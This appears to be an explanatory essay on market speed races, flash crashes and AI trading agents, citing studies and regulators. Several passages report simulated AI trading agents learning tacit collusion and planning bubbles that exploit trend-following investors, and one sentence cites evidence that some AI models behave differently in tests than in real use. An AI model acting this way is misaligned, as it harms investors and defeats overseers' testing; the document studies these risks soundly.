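The six leading firms in London met in tens of thousands of races a day. Firms that meet so often might be expected to cooperate, either by leaving each other's stale quotes alone or by agreeing not to buy faster equipment. The first arrangement would help investors because firms could more safely post quotes with a narrow spread. The second would save the firms money, but they would keep sniping stale quotes, and investors would pay as much as before.

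Anonymity is one obstacle to a truce between firms. A firm whose quote gets sniped generally can't see who did it, and Capponi and Zhu note that investments in speed are private too. Luck is a smaller problem. If six equally fast firms shared the roughly 54,000 daily races in FTSE 100 stocks, each would win about 9,000, and chance would usually change that by no more than a couple of hundred. A firm that won only 8,000 could tell by the evening that something had changed, but not which rival to punish. If it sniped everyone in response, it would also punish the firms that had kept the truce.

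The prize also goes entirely to the winner. If six firms share the prizes equally, a firm that secretly becomes slightly faster can go from a sixth of the prizes to nearly all of them. Ignoring the cost of the equipment, its extra payoff g is then 5π, and if a renewed arms race would use up all the profits, the truce holds only if

ρτ ≤ ln(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.18.

The lag τ here is the time the other firms need to notice and build equally fast equipment, which may be a year even though they trade in microseconds. If it is a year, ρ has to be below about 18% a year for the truce to hold, and ρ includes the risk that the truce fails for some other reason.

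Even six patient firms that trusted each other would have to worry about a seventh, because a truce makes the business more profitable and so attracts newcomers who never agreed to it. A newcomer only has to be slightly faster than the speed the members have settled on, so members become easier to beat as they spend less on equipment.

The exchange could end the race by changing its rules, for example by processing orders in batches. But exchanges have a reason not to, because they earn money by selling fast connections and space for computers next to their own.

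### Shopping agents that take the first offer

Sellers could end up in a similar race if the agents that shop for people favour whoever answers first. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft. Language models acted for customers who wanted, for example, a restaurant with certain dishes and outdoor seating, and other agents acted for the businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay. Its instructions were to find the cheapest business that met every requirement.

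When an ideal search gave them the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. For most of the leading models, the order of three identical businesses in the search results also didn't affect which one they chose.

The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model chose the first offer 60–100% of the time, and the third offer's share was often close to zero. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time without waiting for another. The effect was mildest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first typically gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

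Accepting the first offer harms a customer only if a better one would have arrived later. There were signs of this harm when another of the experiments increased the number of search results from 3 to 100. Customers were 4.3% worse off with GPT-4o, 44% worse off with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% worse off with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted one of the early offers. Confusion from the longer list could also explain part of the loss.

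With customers like these, a business may gain more from answering a second sooner than from cutting its price. As with the traders' cables, no business gains an advantage if all become equally fast. The race also discourages careful thought, because a seller's agent that takes half a minute to check its stock and work out a good price could lose the sale to one that guesses.

These models are now more than a year old, but researchers still take the problem seriously. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests agents that make bookings, first checks whether an agent simply takes the first option. If it does, its choices don't show how it weighs price and quality.

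Moving first can also influence the price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language models traded by posting offers to buy and sell. The first offer varied widely between runs, but the other side's opening offers clustered around it, though the rules didn't require this.

A customer's agent can avoid most of this, without needing anyone else's agreement, by waiting a minute and comparing all the offers. Waiting doesn't help when many agents want the same thing, such as the last room in a hotel. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that current technical standards cover how an agent reaches a service, pays for it and proves its identity, but not who gets the room when several agents ask for it. Unless the hotel sets a rule, the room will probably go to the fastest agent.

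## Flash crashes: how fast withdrawal feeds on itself

Many firms that snipe stale quotes also post quotes themselves. A market maker is a firm that keeps quotes to both buy and sell in the market all day. Its quotes provide liquidity, which is the ability to trade a lot quickly without moving the price much.

In many electronic markets, no rule requires these firms to stay, and their programs can cancel every quote within milliseconds. One firm leaving has little effect, but each departure makes the next sale move the price further, which gives the remaining firms more reason to leave. If enough of them do, a flash crash can follow.

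### 6 May 2010

American share prices had been falling all day, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the sale and what followed in a joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017).

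At first, high-frequency traders and other firms bought the contracts. Some were arbitrageurs, who bought futures and sold the matching shares at the same time, so the selling pressure spread to the stock market. The high-frequency traders, who never hold much for long, soon began to sell too. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the futures fell about 3%.

With few other buyers left, the fast traders passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. According to the official figures in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, from the trade publication FOW, these traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, about 49% of all trading, but kept only about 200 more than they had started with. The fund company's program counted all of this as volume. Under its 9% rule, it had to sell another 2,430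 contracts for 27,000 traded, about twelve times what the fast traders had kept.

By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic check on the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds because the waiting sell orders would have pushed the price down too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. By 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the fall.

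Individual shares fared worse. Many market makers' programs had paused automatically when prices moved past preset limits, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. According to the regulators, the staff worried about faulty data, mounting losses and trades that an exchange might later cancel, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Without these firms' usual quotes, some sell orders met only "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent, which market makers had posted to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades.

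### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and his coauthors had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including which accounts traded. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked those that bought and sold throughout the day but never built up a large position. They called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the other 190 or so Market Makers.

| | High Frequency Traders | Market Makers |
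|---|---|---|
| Share of trading, 3–5 May | 34% | 10% |
| Share of trading, 6 May | 29% | 9% |
| Largest combined position | about 4,000 contracts | under 1,500 contracts |
| Response to price changes during the fall | much the same as before | clearly different |
| Shortly before the pause | sold about 2,000 contracts | kept what they had bought |

The 16 fast accounts kept trading on 6 May in much the same way as on the days before, and because total volume more than doubled, they traded more contracts than usual. But they normally held few contracts at a time. During the fall, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The two groups in the table never held more than 6,000 between them, less than a fifth of that. Arbitrageurs and similar traders bought most of the rest.

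Fast traders' normal behavior can still make a fall worse. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of all sales to traders with standing offers to buy, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold this way before the price dropped a step and only 15% of the first 100 after it. Kirilenko and colleagues see this as a sign of sniping. In a thin market, sniping uses up the last offers at each price when there are few behind them.

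The trigger for the crash is still in dispute. The seller was reportedly the fund company Waddell & Reed, which rejected the blame, and FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* put its trades at only about 1% of the day's volume. The data company Nanex blamed floods of quotes that delayed price information. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012), Nanex also argued that the seller's program sold only by posting offers for buyers to accept, and did most of its selling after the price hit bottom.

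Nanex seems to be wrong about the program waiting to trade, since Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. But Nanex's argument about the timing has some merit, because the program still had about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts to sell when the market paused.

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, argued that its market had stayed orderly and that the crisis was in shares. At the worst moment, the futures price moved within a range a fifth as wide as that of a fund tracking the same index. But CME has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its market did need the five-second pause.

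In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with pushing the price down by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. But he had used such orders on many other days without causing a crash, so the orders alone can't explain this one.

### How a small fall grows

If the feedback is strong enough, it matters less what gave the first push. Suppose that every time the price falls by one unit, it triggers sales that push it down by another k units. Those k units trigger a further fall of k², and so on. The total fall is

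1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

if k is below 1. With k = 0.5 the fall doubles, and with k = 0.9 it becomes ten times as large. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the price falls until something outside the loop stops it.

k depends on how many sales a fall triggers and how far each sale moves the price. Suppose each 0.1% fall triggers sales of 200 contracts, because some investors have told their brokers to sell if the price drops to a certain level. If the market makers' quotes can absorb 1,000 contracts for every 0.1%, then k is 0.2 and the total fall is only 1.25 times the first one. If four-fifths of those quotes disappear, the same 200 contracts push the price down by 0.1%, and k is 1. In the E-mini market, more than 99% of the offers to buy had disappeared.

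Like the sellers' pricing rules, the formula doesn't include the length of a round, but shorter rounds leave less time for new buyers to arrive. A pension fund might be glad to buy at a 5% discount, but its staff have to notice the fall, check that there is no bad news and place an order.

Suppose that such buyers take five minutes to arrive and then stop the fall immediately. This is how far the price has dropped by then, after a first fall of 0.1%:

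| One round every | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| 10 seconds | 0.96% | 18% |
| 1 second | 1% | the whole price, after 48 seconds |

When k is 0.9, the fall can't exceed 1%, so faster rounds only bring it closer to that limit. When k is 1.1, the size of the fall depends almost entirely on how many rounds happen before the buyers arrive. In a real market, k wouldn't stay at 1.1 until the price reached zero, because low prices attract buyers and the waiting sell orders run out.

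Buyers can use fast programs too. If they speed up as much as the sellers, the number of rounds before they arrive stays the same, and the price falls by the same amount. The pause in 2010 suggests that this sometimes happens. It lasted five seconds, which is far too short for a pension fund to check the news but was long enough for offers to buy to return. Those offers probably came from programs or from people already watching the screen.

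Speed can raise k directly when a program bases its sales on the volume traded over a fixed period. Suppose each contract the fund company's program sells changes hands n times within a minute before a long-term investor takes it. Each sale then adds n contracts to the volume, and under the 9% rule the program sells another 0.09n contracts in the next minute. If n is above 11, the program sells more every minute. Traders on an exchange floor would struggle to pass a contract along eleven times in a minute, but computers can do it easily.

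### Is leaving a failure to cooperate?

Market makers face each other every day, so the prospect of future interactions might keep them in the market, depending on why they would otherwise leave.

One view is that a flash crash resembles a bank run. A sound bank can fail if enough depositors fear that the others will withdraw, and each depositor is then right to withdraw too. Suppose ten market makers face a wave of 30,000 contracts and each can hold 4,000. If at least eight stay, they can absorb all the contracts, the price recovers, and each of them earns $1 million. If fewer stay, the price collapses and each that stayed loses $4 million. A market maker that leaves earns nothing either way.

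All ten firms staying is an equilibrium even if they never meet again, and so is all ten leaving. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma because no firm gains by leaving when the others stay. A firm should stay only if it thinks there is at least an 80% chance that seven or more of the other nine will. If the others decide independently, it must believe that each has at least about an 82% chance of staying. A sudden fall in price, with no news to explain it, could easily lower its estimate below that level.

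Fast cancellation makes firms' belief that others will stay in the market more fragile. If every firm plans to stay until it sees another leave, a single false alarm can empty the market before anyone investigates.

Later rewards could encourage firms to keep trading through a crash, but these markets offer few. Trading in the E-mini is anonymous, so nobody can favour a firm that stayed or punish one that left. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges even took some rewards away. They cancelled purchases of shares at a 70% discount, for example. A firm that had already resold those shares at a price too close to normal for the sale to be cancelled then owed shares it didn't have.

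Suppose instead that an exchange recorded which firms stayed and gave them a fee reduction worth $2,000 a day. Over 250 trading days, that comes to $500,000 a year, which has a present value of $5 million at an effective discount rate of 10% a year. This exceeds the $4 million that a firm could save by leaving, so even a firm that expected the others to go would stay. As with an agent tempted to empty a shared account, the decision depends on the value of the relationship, not the speed of the response. The exchange would need to define staying strictly, though, because firms also met a formal duty to quote by posting stub quotes.

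The opposing view is that the market makers were never cooperating. They hadn't agreed to support the price, and their programs stopped trading at limits set long before. On this view, a flash crash is an overload, and the remedy is more capacity or slower selling.

For the futures market, the evidence favours this mechanical view. The fast accounts hardly changed their behaviour, and all the intermediaries together, even at the largest positions they ever took, could have absorbed only a small part of the selling. They would not have had room for 34,000 contracts even with perfect trust. The bank-run view fits the market for individual shares better, because people there had to decide whether to restart their programs, and they partly feared what everyone else's selling might mean. But they also worried about faulty data and cancelled trades, which would have been reasons to stay out even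 if they had been sure every other firm would return.

### Thousands of smaller jumps

Researchers have also looked for the pattern of the 2010 crash on a smaller scale. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted a crash whenever a price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds, and a jump whenever a price rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and jumps, or roughly a dozen per trading day.

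The sizes of events that lasted over a second followed the usual pattern for large price movements. As events got shorter, this pattern broke down at about 0.65 seconds for crashes and 0.95 seconds for upward jumps. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to notice that a king is in checkmate, so Johnson and colleagues concluded that people drop out of the market at this timescale and machines trade only with each other. In the version they published a year later, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, they argue that this is a new kind of behaviour, not just a faster form of the old one.

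Their explanation is crowding. Very fast programs have to be simple, so there are fewer different strategies than traders, and many traders buy or sell at the same moment without coordinating. If 1,000 traders each chose at random, the numbers of buyers and sellers would typically differ by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the 1,000 share only sixteen strategies, the formula in the 2012 paper gives a typical difference of between 144 and 204. Doubling the number of traders doubles this difference under crowding, but increases it by only about 40% if they act independently.

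Golub, Keane and Poon have a more ordinary explanation. An American broker normally has to send an order to whichever exchange has the best price. An "intermarket sweep order" lets a trader buy or sell immediately on one exchange, as long as the trader also sends orders to trade against the best quotes elsewhere. But the rule protects only the best quote on each exchange, so a large sweep order can fill at worse and worse prices on one exchange while better, unprotected offers remain on another.

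Golub and colleagues used almost the same definition to examine 5,140 crashes and jumps from four turbulent months. They traced 68% to sweep orders and couldn't classify 28%. In one crash in October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89, or 1.6%, in under 0.4 seconds and went straight back up. The last 57 of the 58 trades in the fall were marked as part of a sweep order, so a single trader could have caused it, rather than 58 traders panicking in turn.

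More recent data are also evidence against a chain reaction. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded shares and found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. About a third of the 2021 events happened on one day in January, when investors who had bet against certain companies had to buy back shares in them. Of that day's 492 events, 444 were in American Airlines.

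In both years, the gap between the best buy and sell offers widened before an event began. The largest jumps came with little trading, and often a single change in the best quote accounted for nearly the whole movement. Most events happened just after the main trading session opened or closed, when there are few quotes. In the feedback model, a thin market makes the first fall large, and k may be close to zero. Henrichs and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whether people or machines cancelled the missing quotes.

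So most of these small crashes are poor evidence for a cascade among machines. They also show that a little selling can move a price when quotes have been withdrawn, and this same condition makes k large in a bigger crash.

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that fast traders on average stay in the market when prices jump, buying while other traders are selling heavily. They also found little sign that fast traders cause the jumps. But this holds only when one share moves by itself; when several shares jump at the same time, fast traders take more liquidity than they supply.

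This would make sense if each firm limits its total risk. A loss on one share is small for a firm that trades thousands, but when many fall together, the combined losses can bring the firm to its limit. A simultaneous fall is also more likely to reflect news that the firm hasn't seen yet. Either way, fast traders provide support when the market could do without it, but withdraw it in events like the May 2010 flash crash.

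Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) dispute even the reassuring half of this. They studied 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found that fast traders made extreme price movements significantly worse when measured over 1.5 seconds, whereas Brogaard and his coauthors used ten-second periods. Both results could be right if fast traders sell during the first second of a fall and buy during the next few. However, Desagre and colleagues called the traders' behaviour ambiguous in crashes that met Nanex's definition.

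### Government bonds in 2014

Prices can also jump upwards in a flash event, even in one of the world's most liquid markets. On 15 October 2014, between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. in New York, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rose back. Bond prices move in the opposite direction to yields, so the price rose suddenly and then fell. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but investigators from five official bodies found no news that explained those twelve minutes (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, 2015).

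Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, notes that the number of available quotes dropped after the retail figures, while trading continued without interruption and reached record levels. A market can therefore be extremely busy and still have little liquidity, as the E-mini market did during the seconds of hot-potato trading.

This time the slower firms withdrew further. InvestmentNews' *Banks and speed traders faulted for huge Oct. 15 Treasury price swing* (2015) reported that banks cut back their market making during six of those minutes and for a while posted few or no offers on one side of the market. The *FIA PTG Statement on the Joint Staff Report* (2015) said that members of the FIA Principal Traders Group, many of them high-frequency firms, kept quoting narrow spreads. The group represents those firms, but officials also found that they kept trading throughout, though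 in smaller amounts at a time.

The investigators didn't settle on a cause, and called the reasons for the continued heavy trading "an open question", according to JD Supra. The episode suggests that slower traders also abandon markets. A bank that is slow to find a better price can still cancel its quotes quickly.

### Forced sales of cryptocurrency in 2025

In the 2010 crash, many of the forced sales came from investors' standing instructions. Cryptocurrency markets have a larger source of forced sales, because traders often borrow most of the money they bet. Someone who puts up $10 to hold $100 of Bitcoin loses the whole $10 if the price falls by 10%. To protect the lender, the exchange's program sells the position shortly before that point, at whatever price it can get. Exchanges call this a liquidation, and each one can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

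If a 1% fall triggers $500 million of liquidations and the market can absorb $1 billion for each 1%, k is 0.5 and the total fall is twice the first one. If market makers withdraw half of their quotes, the market can absorb only $500 million for each 1%, and k rises to 1.

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than 10% within hours, and many smaller cryptocurrencies fell much further. Exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of positions in about a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. The fall began with news and prices recovered only partly, so feedback can explain only part of the drop.

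Part of the feedback was confined to Binance, where many traders had pledged USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, as security for their loans. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued the security at its own market price, so the drop exposed these traders to liquidation.

Some exchanges also ran short of money to cover the losses of liquidated traders, so they closed profitable positions on the other side, a procedure known as auto-deleveraging. This can badly hurt a market maker that has hedged its purchases. A firm that buys falling coins often also bets on a lower price, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. If the exchange closes the bet, the firm still owns the coins but has lost its protection. A firm that expects this has good reason to stop buying early. Like the cancelled share trades of 2010, auto-deleveraging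 can leave those who stayed in the market worse off than those who left.

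## AI trading agents: collusion and shared reactions

Market makers that could rely on each other to stay in the market would make a crash less likely. But traders can also cooperate at other investors' expense, and in simulations learning agents do so without anyone telling them to. Agents that cooperate in this way on ordinary days may still all sell at once when prices fall, because they use the same models or risk rules.

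### Earning more by trading less

Suppose two speculators learn that a share is worth $1.20 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by one cent, so each makes the other's purchases more expensive. For simplicity, assume they pay the final price for every share.

| | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does the best it can | 40,000 each | 80 cents | $16,000 each |
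| Both hold back | 30,000 each | 60 cents | $18,000 each |
| One holds back, one cheats | 30,000 and 45,000 | 75 cents | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Holding back is a form of tacit collusion. The extra $4,000 comes from the investors who trade with the speculators. The price also becomes less informative, because it moves only half the way to the share's true value instead of two-thirds. With grim trigger, holding back is more profitable than deviating if δ is at least about 0.53.

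Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used Q-learning agents as the speculators in a simulated market. A market maker set the price, some investors traded at random, and others traded without regard to news about the share. Although the agents remembered only the previous period's price and value, they learned to limit their trading and earned more than competing speculators would have. The market became less liquid and its prices less accurate.

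In a later summary of the experiments, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) reports that the agents colluded when there was little random trading and when there was a lot, but not in between. Dou and his coauthors call the experiments a qualitative proof of concept, so the pattern matters more than the size of the profits.

### Punishment and bad luck

When there is little noise, the threat of punishment sustains collusion. The agents can't see each other's orders, so they rely on the price, a noisy signal like the one the lysine cartel watched. In the table, a cheater raises the price by 75 cents instead of 60. The other speculator can spot the extra 15 cents if random orders usually move the price by two or three cents, but not if they move it by 50.

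Dou and colleagues found direct evidence of this. Large, unexpected price movements made the agents trade about as aggressively as they would under competition, which reduced everyone's profits. Collusion was stronger when speculators were fewer or more patient, as the theory predicts.

This kind of collusion requires more than low noise, because the market maker also learns from the speculators' orders. If the price fully reflected what those orders revealed, the speculators would have almost no profit to protect. Prices must therefore reveal a cheater's orders without fully adjusting to the information behind them. In the simulated market, the investors who ignore news can keep the price from adjusting fully.

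When there is a lot of noise, punishment can't work, but the agents may hold back anyway because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose cautious trading earns an agent $100 a round. Aggressive trading earns $110 on average, but luck adds or subtracts $200 each time. The agent starts with correct estimates, trades aggressively and loses $90. If the latest round counts for a tenth of the estimate, the new one is

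0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × (−90) = $90.

That estimate is below $100, so the agent returns to cautious trading and rarely collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. If good luck had raised the estimate to $130, the agent would have kept trading aggressively, and later rounds would have corrected it. If luck added or subtracted only $20, the agent would give up aggressive trading only after seven bad rounds in a row.

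When both agents make this mistake, they trade less aggressively and both earn more. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity", to distinguish it from collusion enforced by punishment, which Goldstein calls "artificial intelligence". It works only if the agents use equally simple algorithms, since a better trader could profit by trading aggressively against them.

Faster trading would probably weaken the threat of punishment, because each price change would contain less evidence of cheating. The agents might then stop colluding, or collude through the learning bias instead, with no punishment for regulators to detect.

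It is hard to check whether any of this happens in real markets. Dou and colleagues cite a claim by Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that machines in high-frequency trading had started to cooperate by themselves. But as Goldstein acknowledges, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. He argues that the simulations are still credible because an AI agent, unlike a person in an experiment, doesn't know it is in a laboratory. That answers one objection, but real markets have many more kinds of traders than the simulations, and those traders change their methods.

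### Agents that plan a bubble

The agents in these simulations only react to past results. A sequel by the same researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, studies agents that also anticipate how their trades will affect later prices. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes how such agents could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback investors", who buy when a price has risen and sell when it has fallen.

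Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102. Speculators who only trade on the news might buy at $101 on average and earn $1 a share. Speculators who plan ahead might keep buying until the price reaches $103. Trend-following investors see the rise and buy from the speculators, pushing the price to $106. If the speculators bought at $101.50 on average and sold at $104.50, they earn $3 a share. The price then falls back to $102, and the trend followers bear the loss.

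Other traders could stop this by selling as soon as the price passed $102, but in the model they have too little money. The speculators also have to cooperate, since each would like to sell just before the others. According to Goldstein, the agents solve this problem without communicating, in a way that partly resembles the threat of punishment in the earlier study. The simpler agents, which only react, don't produce these bubbles.

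Here cooperation makes the market less stable. A speculator that defected by selling early would shorten the bubble, so anything that strengthens cooperation among the speculators, including faster punishment, could make the price swings larger.

### Crises without a plan

Agents can also cause a crisis together without planning ahead or punishing each other. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, simulated Q-learning traders who each decided whether to join a speculative attack, such as a bet against a currency that a central bank is defending. Attacking is profitable only if enough others attack. Each round was a new copy of the same one-off game, so traders could not reward or punish each other in later rounds.

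Yang found that the trading agents could settle on attacking even without any information about the strength of the economy. In an earlier experiment, people who knew what a successful attack would pay coordinated on the crisis only 12% of the time. The difference between people and agents was greatest when information was poor. People then tended to underestimate how likely others were to attack, while the agents behaved as if they overestimated it. The agents also sometimes coordinated on irrelevant news.

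More accurate private information made crises less likely in Yang's simulations. When the economy's strength was very uncertain, public information made the agents more cautious on average but also made it harder to predict when they would attack.

Traders can act together without learning from each other or expecting anything in return when they follow similar instructions. In October 1987, investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", a formula for selling as prices fell. In August 2007, funds that had used computers to choose similar shares all sold them at the same time.

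Language models may make such similarity more common. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the share's apparent value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. More capable models traded more alike, even after the researchers set aside trades that would correct a wrong price. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so this is limited evidence for a general trend. But if the trend is real, investors can't avoid trading alike simply by using models from different companies.

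### When AI agents manage people's savings

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated what could happen if AI agents managed 1% to 15% of the stock market for ordinary investors. In the simulation, each client has an agent that forms opinions about shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades immediately.

Kohli first calculated how independent these agents' opinions would be. In September 2026, one provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide, so two randomly chosen users had about a 66% chance of using the same provider. Kohli assumed that 40% of the variation in opinions came from clients' own circumstances, and that 48% of the rest was common to all providers. The average correlation between two agents' opinions is then

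0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49.

The average opinion of millions of clients varies as much as the average opinion of about two independent investors (1/0.49 ≈ 2). Even if countless small providers shared the market equally, this number would rise only to 3.5.

These shared opinions did not make market-wide falls worse. An agent that rates banks poorly usually sells bank shares and buys others, so most of the money stays in the market. The large falls came from automatic risk rules. Half of the agents reduced their clients' holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved them after a client lost 15%. Clients also consulted their agents more often after large price movements, so more agents updated their portfolios at the same time.

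Kohli measured the damage in the worst 1% of five-day periods, when the agents' own trading pushed the market down by at least 0.62% if they managed 1% of it, 1.41% if they managed 5%, and 2.16% if they managed 15%. Multiplying the agents' share by fifteen made the drop about three and a half times as large, because Kohli assumed that selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far.

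Kohli found the AI agents more harmful than slower software with the same opinions, an older kind of automated adviser that reviews each client once a month, with different clients on different days. The worst falls with the AI agents were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. This estimate is rough, since the ratio with 5% of the market was 1.82, give or take 0.79. It also combines the effects of several differences, because the AI agents checked more often, traded immediately and responded to clients' questions. The shortest step in the model is a day, so the comparison doesn't cover reactions within seconds.

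Most of the damage came from agents selling at the same time, not from a chain reaction. Kohli also ran a harsher version in which every agent followed the risk rules and prices fell in proportion to sales. Even then, each unit of price decline triggered an estimated further fall (k) of only 0.06 units, which makes a fall about 6% deeper.

In replays of past crises, the agents did the most harm when prices fell quickly. With 10% of the market, they would have added 8.6 percentage points to the 40% fall of 2020. In the replay of the slower 2008 decline, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, which made the total fall 1.5 percentage points smaller.

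Using more providers hardly changed the worst market-wide falls, and adding random variation to the agents' opinions backfired. Varying the risk rules worked better. If every agent sells after a 15% loss, they may all sell on the same day, but if their limits range from 10% to 20%, the sales spread out. When Kohli combined varied risk rules with staged trading and a cap on how much the agents could trade together, the worst falls shrank by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. In the 2020 replay, a package of such measures reduced the extra fall from 8.6 points to 2.5, but with a margin of error of 2.6 points.

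Having more providers did help when one of them failed. Kohli fed false, pessimistic news to a single provider's agents for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers.

### Faster crises and official warnings

Kohli's agents follow fixed risk rules and don't consider what the others will do. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) used game theory to study how AI affects crises in which investors have to anticipate each other's actions. They conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe by adding to existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of liquidity.

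Each investor has more to gain from selling when others sell, as in a bank run. If investors all use the same data, they may lose confidence at the same moment. If the others can sell within a second, an investor that stops to check the news may be left with the losses.

But Danielsson and Uthemann think that whether AI makes crises more likely depends on how well the authorities use it themselves. They propose that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms, and set up automatic emergency facilities. In the flash-crash calculation, this would speed up the buyers as well as the sellers.

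Bank of England officials still describe most of this as a future risk. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank committee that monitors threats to the financial system, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He also mentioned herding as a possible risk.

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). She warned that agents could make markets more volatile if they responded in the same way to the same triggers, especially if their goals had drifted from the original ones. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find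 out which features of an agent lead to herding. She also cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, which weakens Goldstein's argument about laboratories, at least for agents that run on language models.

By November, Hall was warning that AI agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month, Hall's committee also examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

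### Could varied agents steady the market?

Variety among trading agents might reduce both collusion and simultaneous selling. The learning bias raises profits only among equally simple algorithms. In pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, a language model and a Q-learning agent had trouble keeping prices high together.

Different kinds of agents also respond differently to stress. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), a researcher described simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. The Q-learning agents tended to act together, and often all withdrew early because earlier rounds had rewarded it. Language models stayed closer to what economic theory recommends and didn't overreact. They also disagreed more about what the others would do, which made the group less predictable but a sudden mass withdrawal less likely.

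This variety could shrink if more capable models do trade more alike. It can also reduce joint selling only if it affects the decisions that cause the selling. In Kohli's simulation, agents with different opinions but similar risk rules still sold together. When the agents held strong opinions, the worst falls were larger if those opinions were independent than if they came from a single provider.

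Human traders could add a different kind of variety, but only if they placed their orders before the agents finished selling. Goldstein expects people to stay in the market because they have information that algorithms lack, such as what a company's customers tell them.

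## Slowing interaction on purpose

People can act before fast agents finish selling only if something makes the agents wait. Exchanges and governments already have several ways to impose a delay. A delay can give people time to check the news, but it also changes how soon cartel members punish a member that cheats and how much evidence they have. It can therefore either break up a cartel or help sustain it.

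### How a delay can break one cartel and create another

Suppose only five online shops have a popular toy in stock, and all their prices are public. Each shop earns $100 a day while all five keep the price high. A shop that undercuts the rest takes every customer and earns about $500 a day until the others respond, after which no shop earns anything. The shortage could end at any moment and lasts three days on average.

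If the shops can change their prices every hour, undercutting is worth about $21 and cooperating is worth $300, so the price stays high. If a regulator allows only one change a day, undercutting is worth $425 and the cartel collapses. The cartel could survive with at most about 16 hours between price changes.

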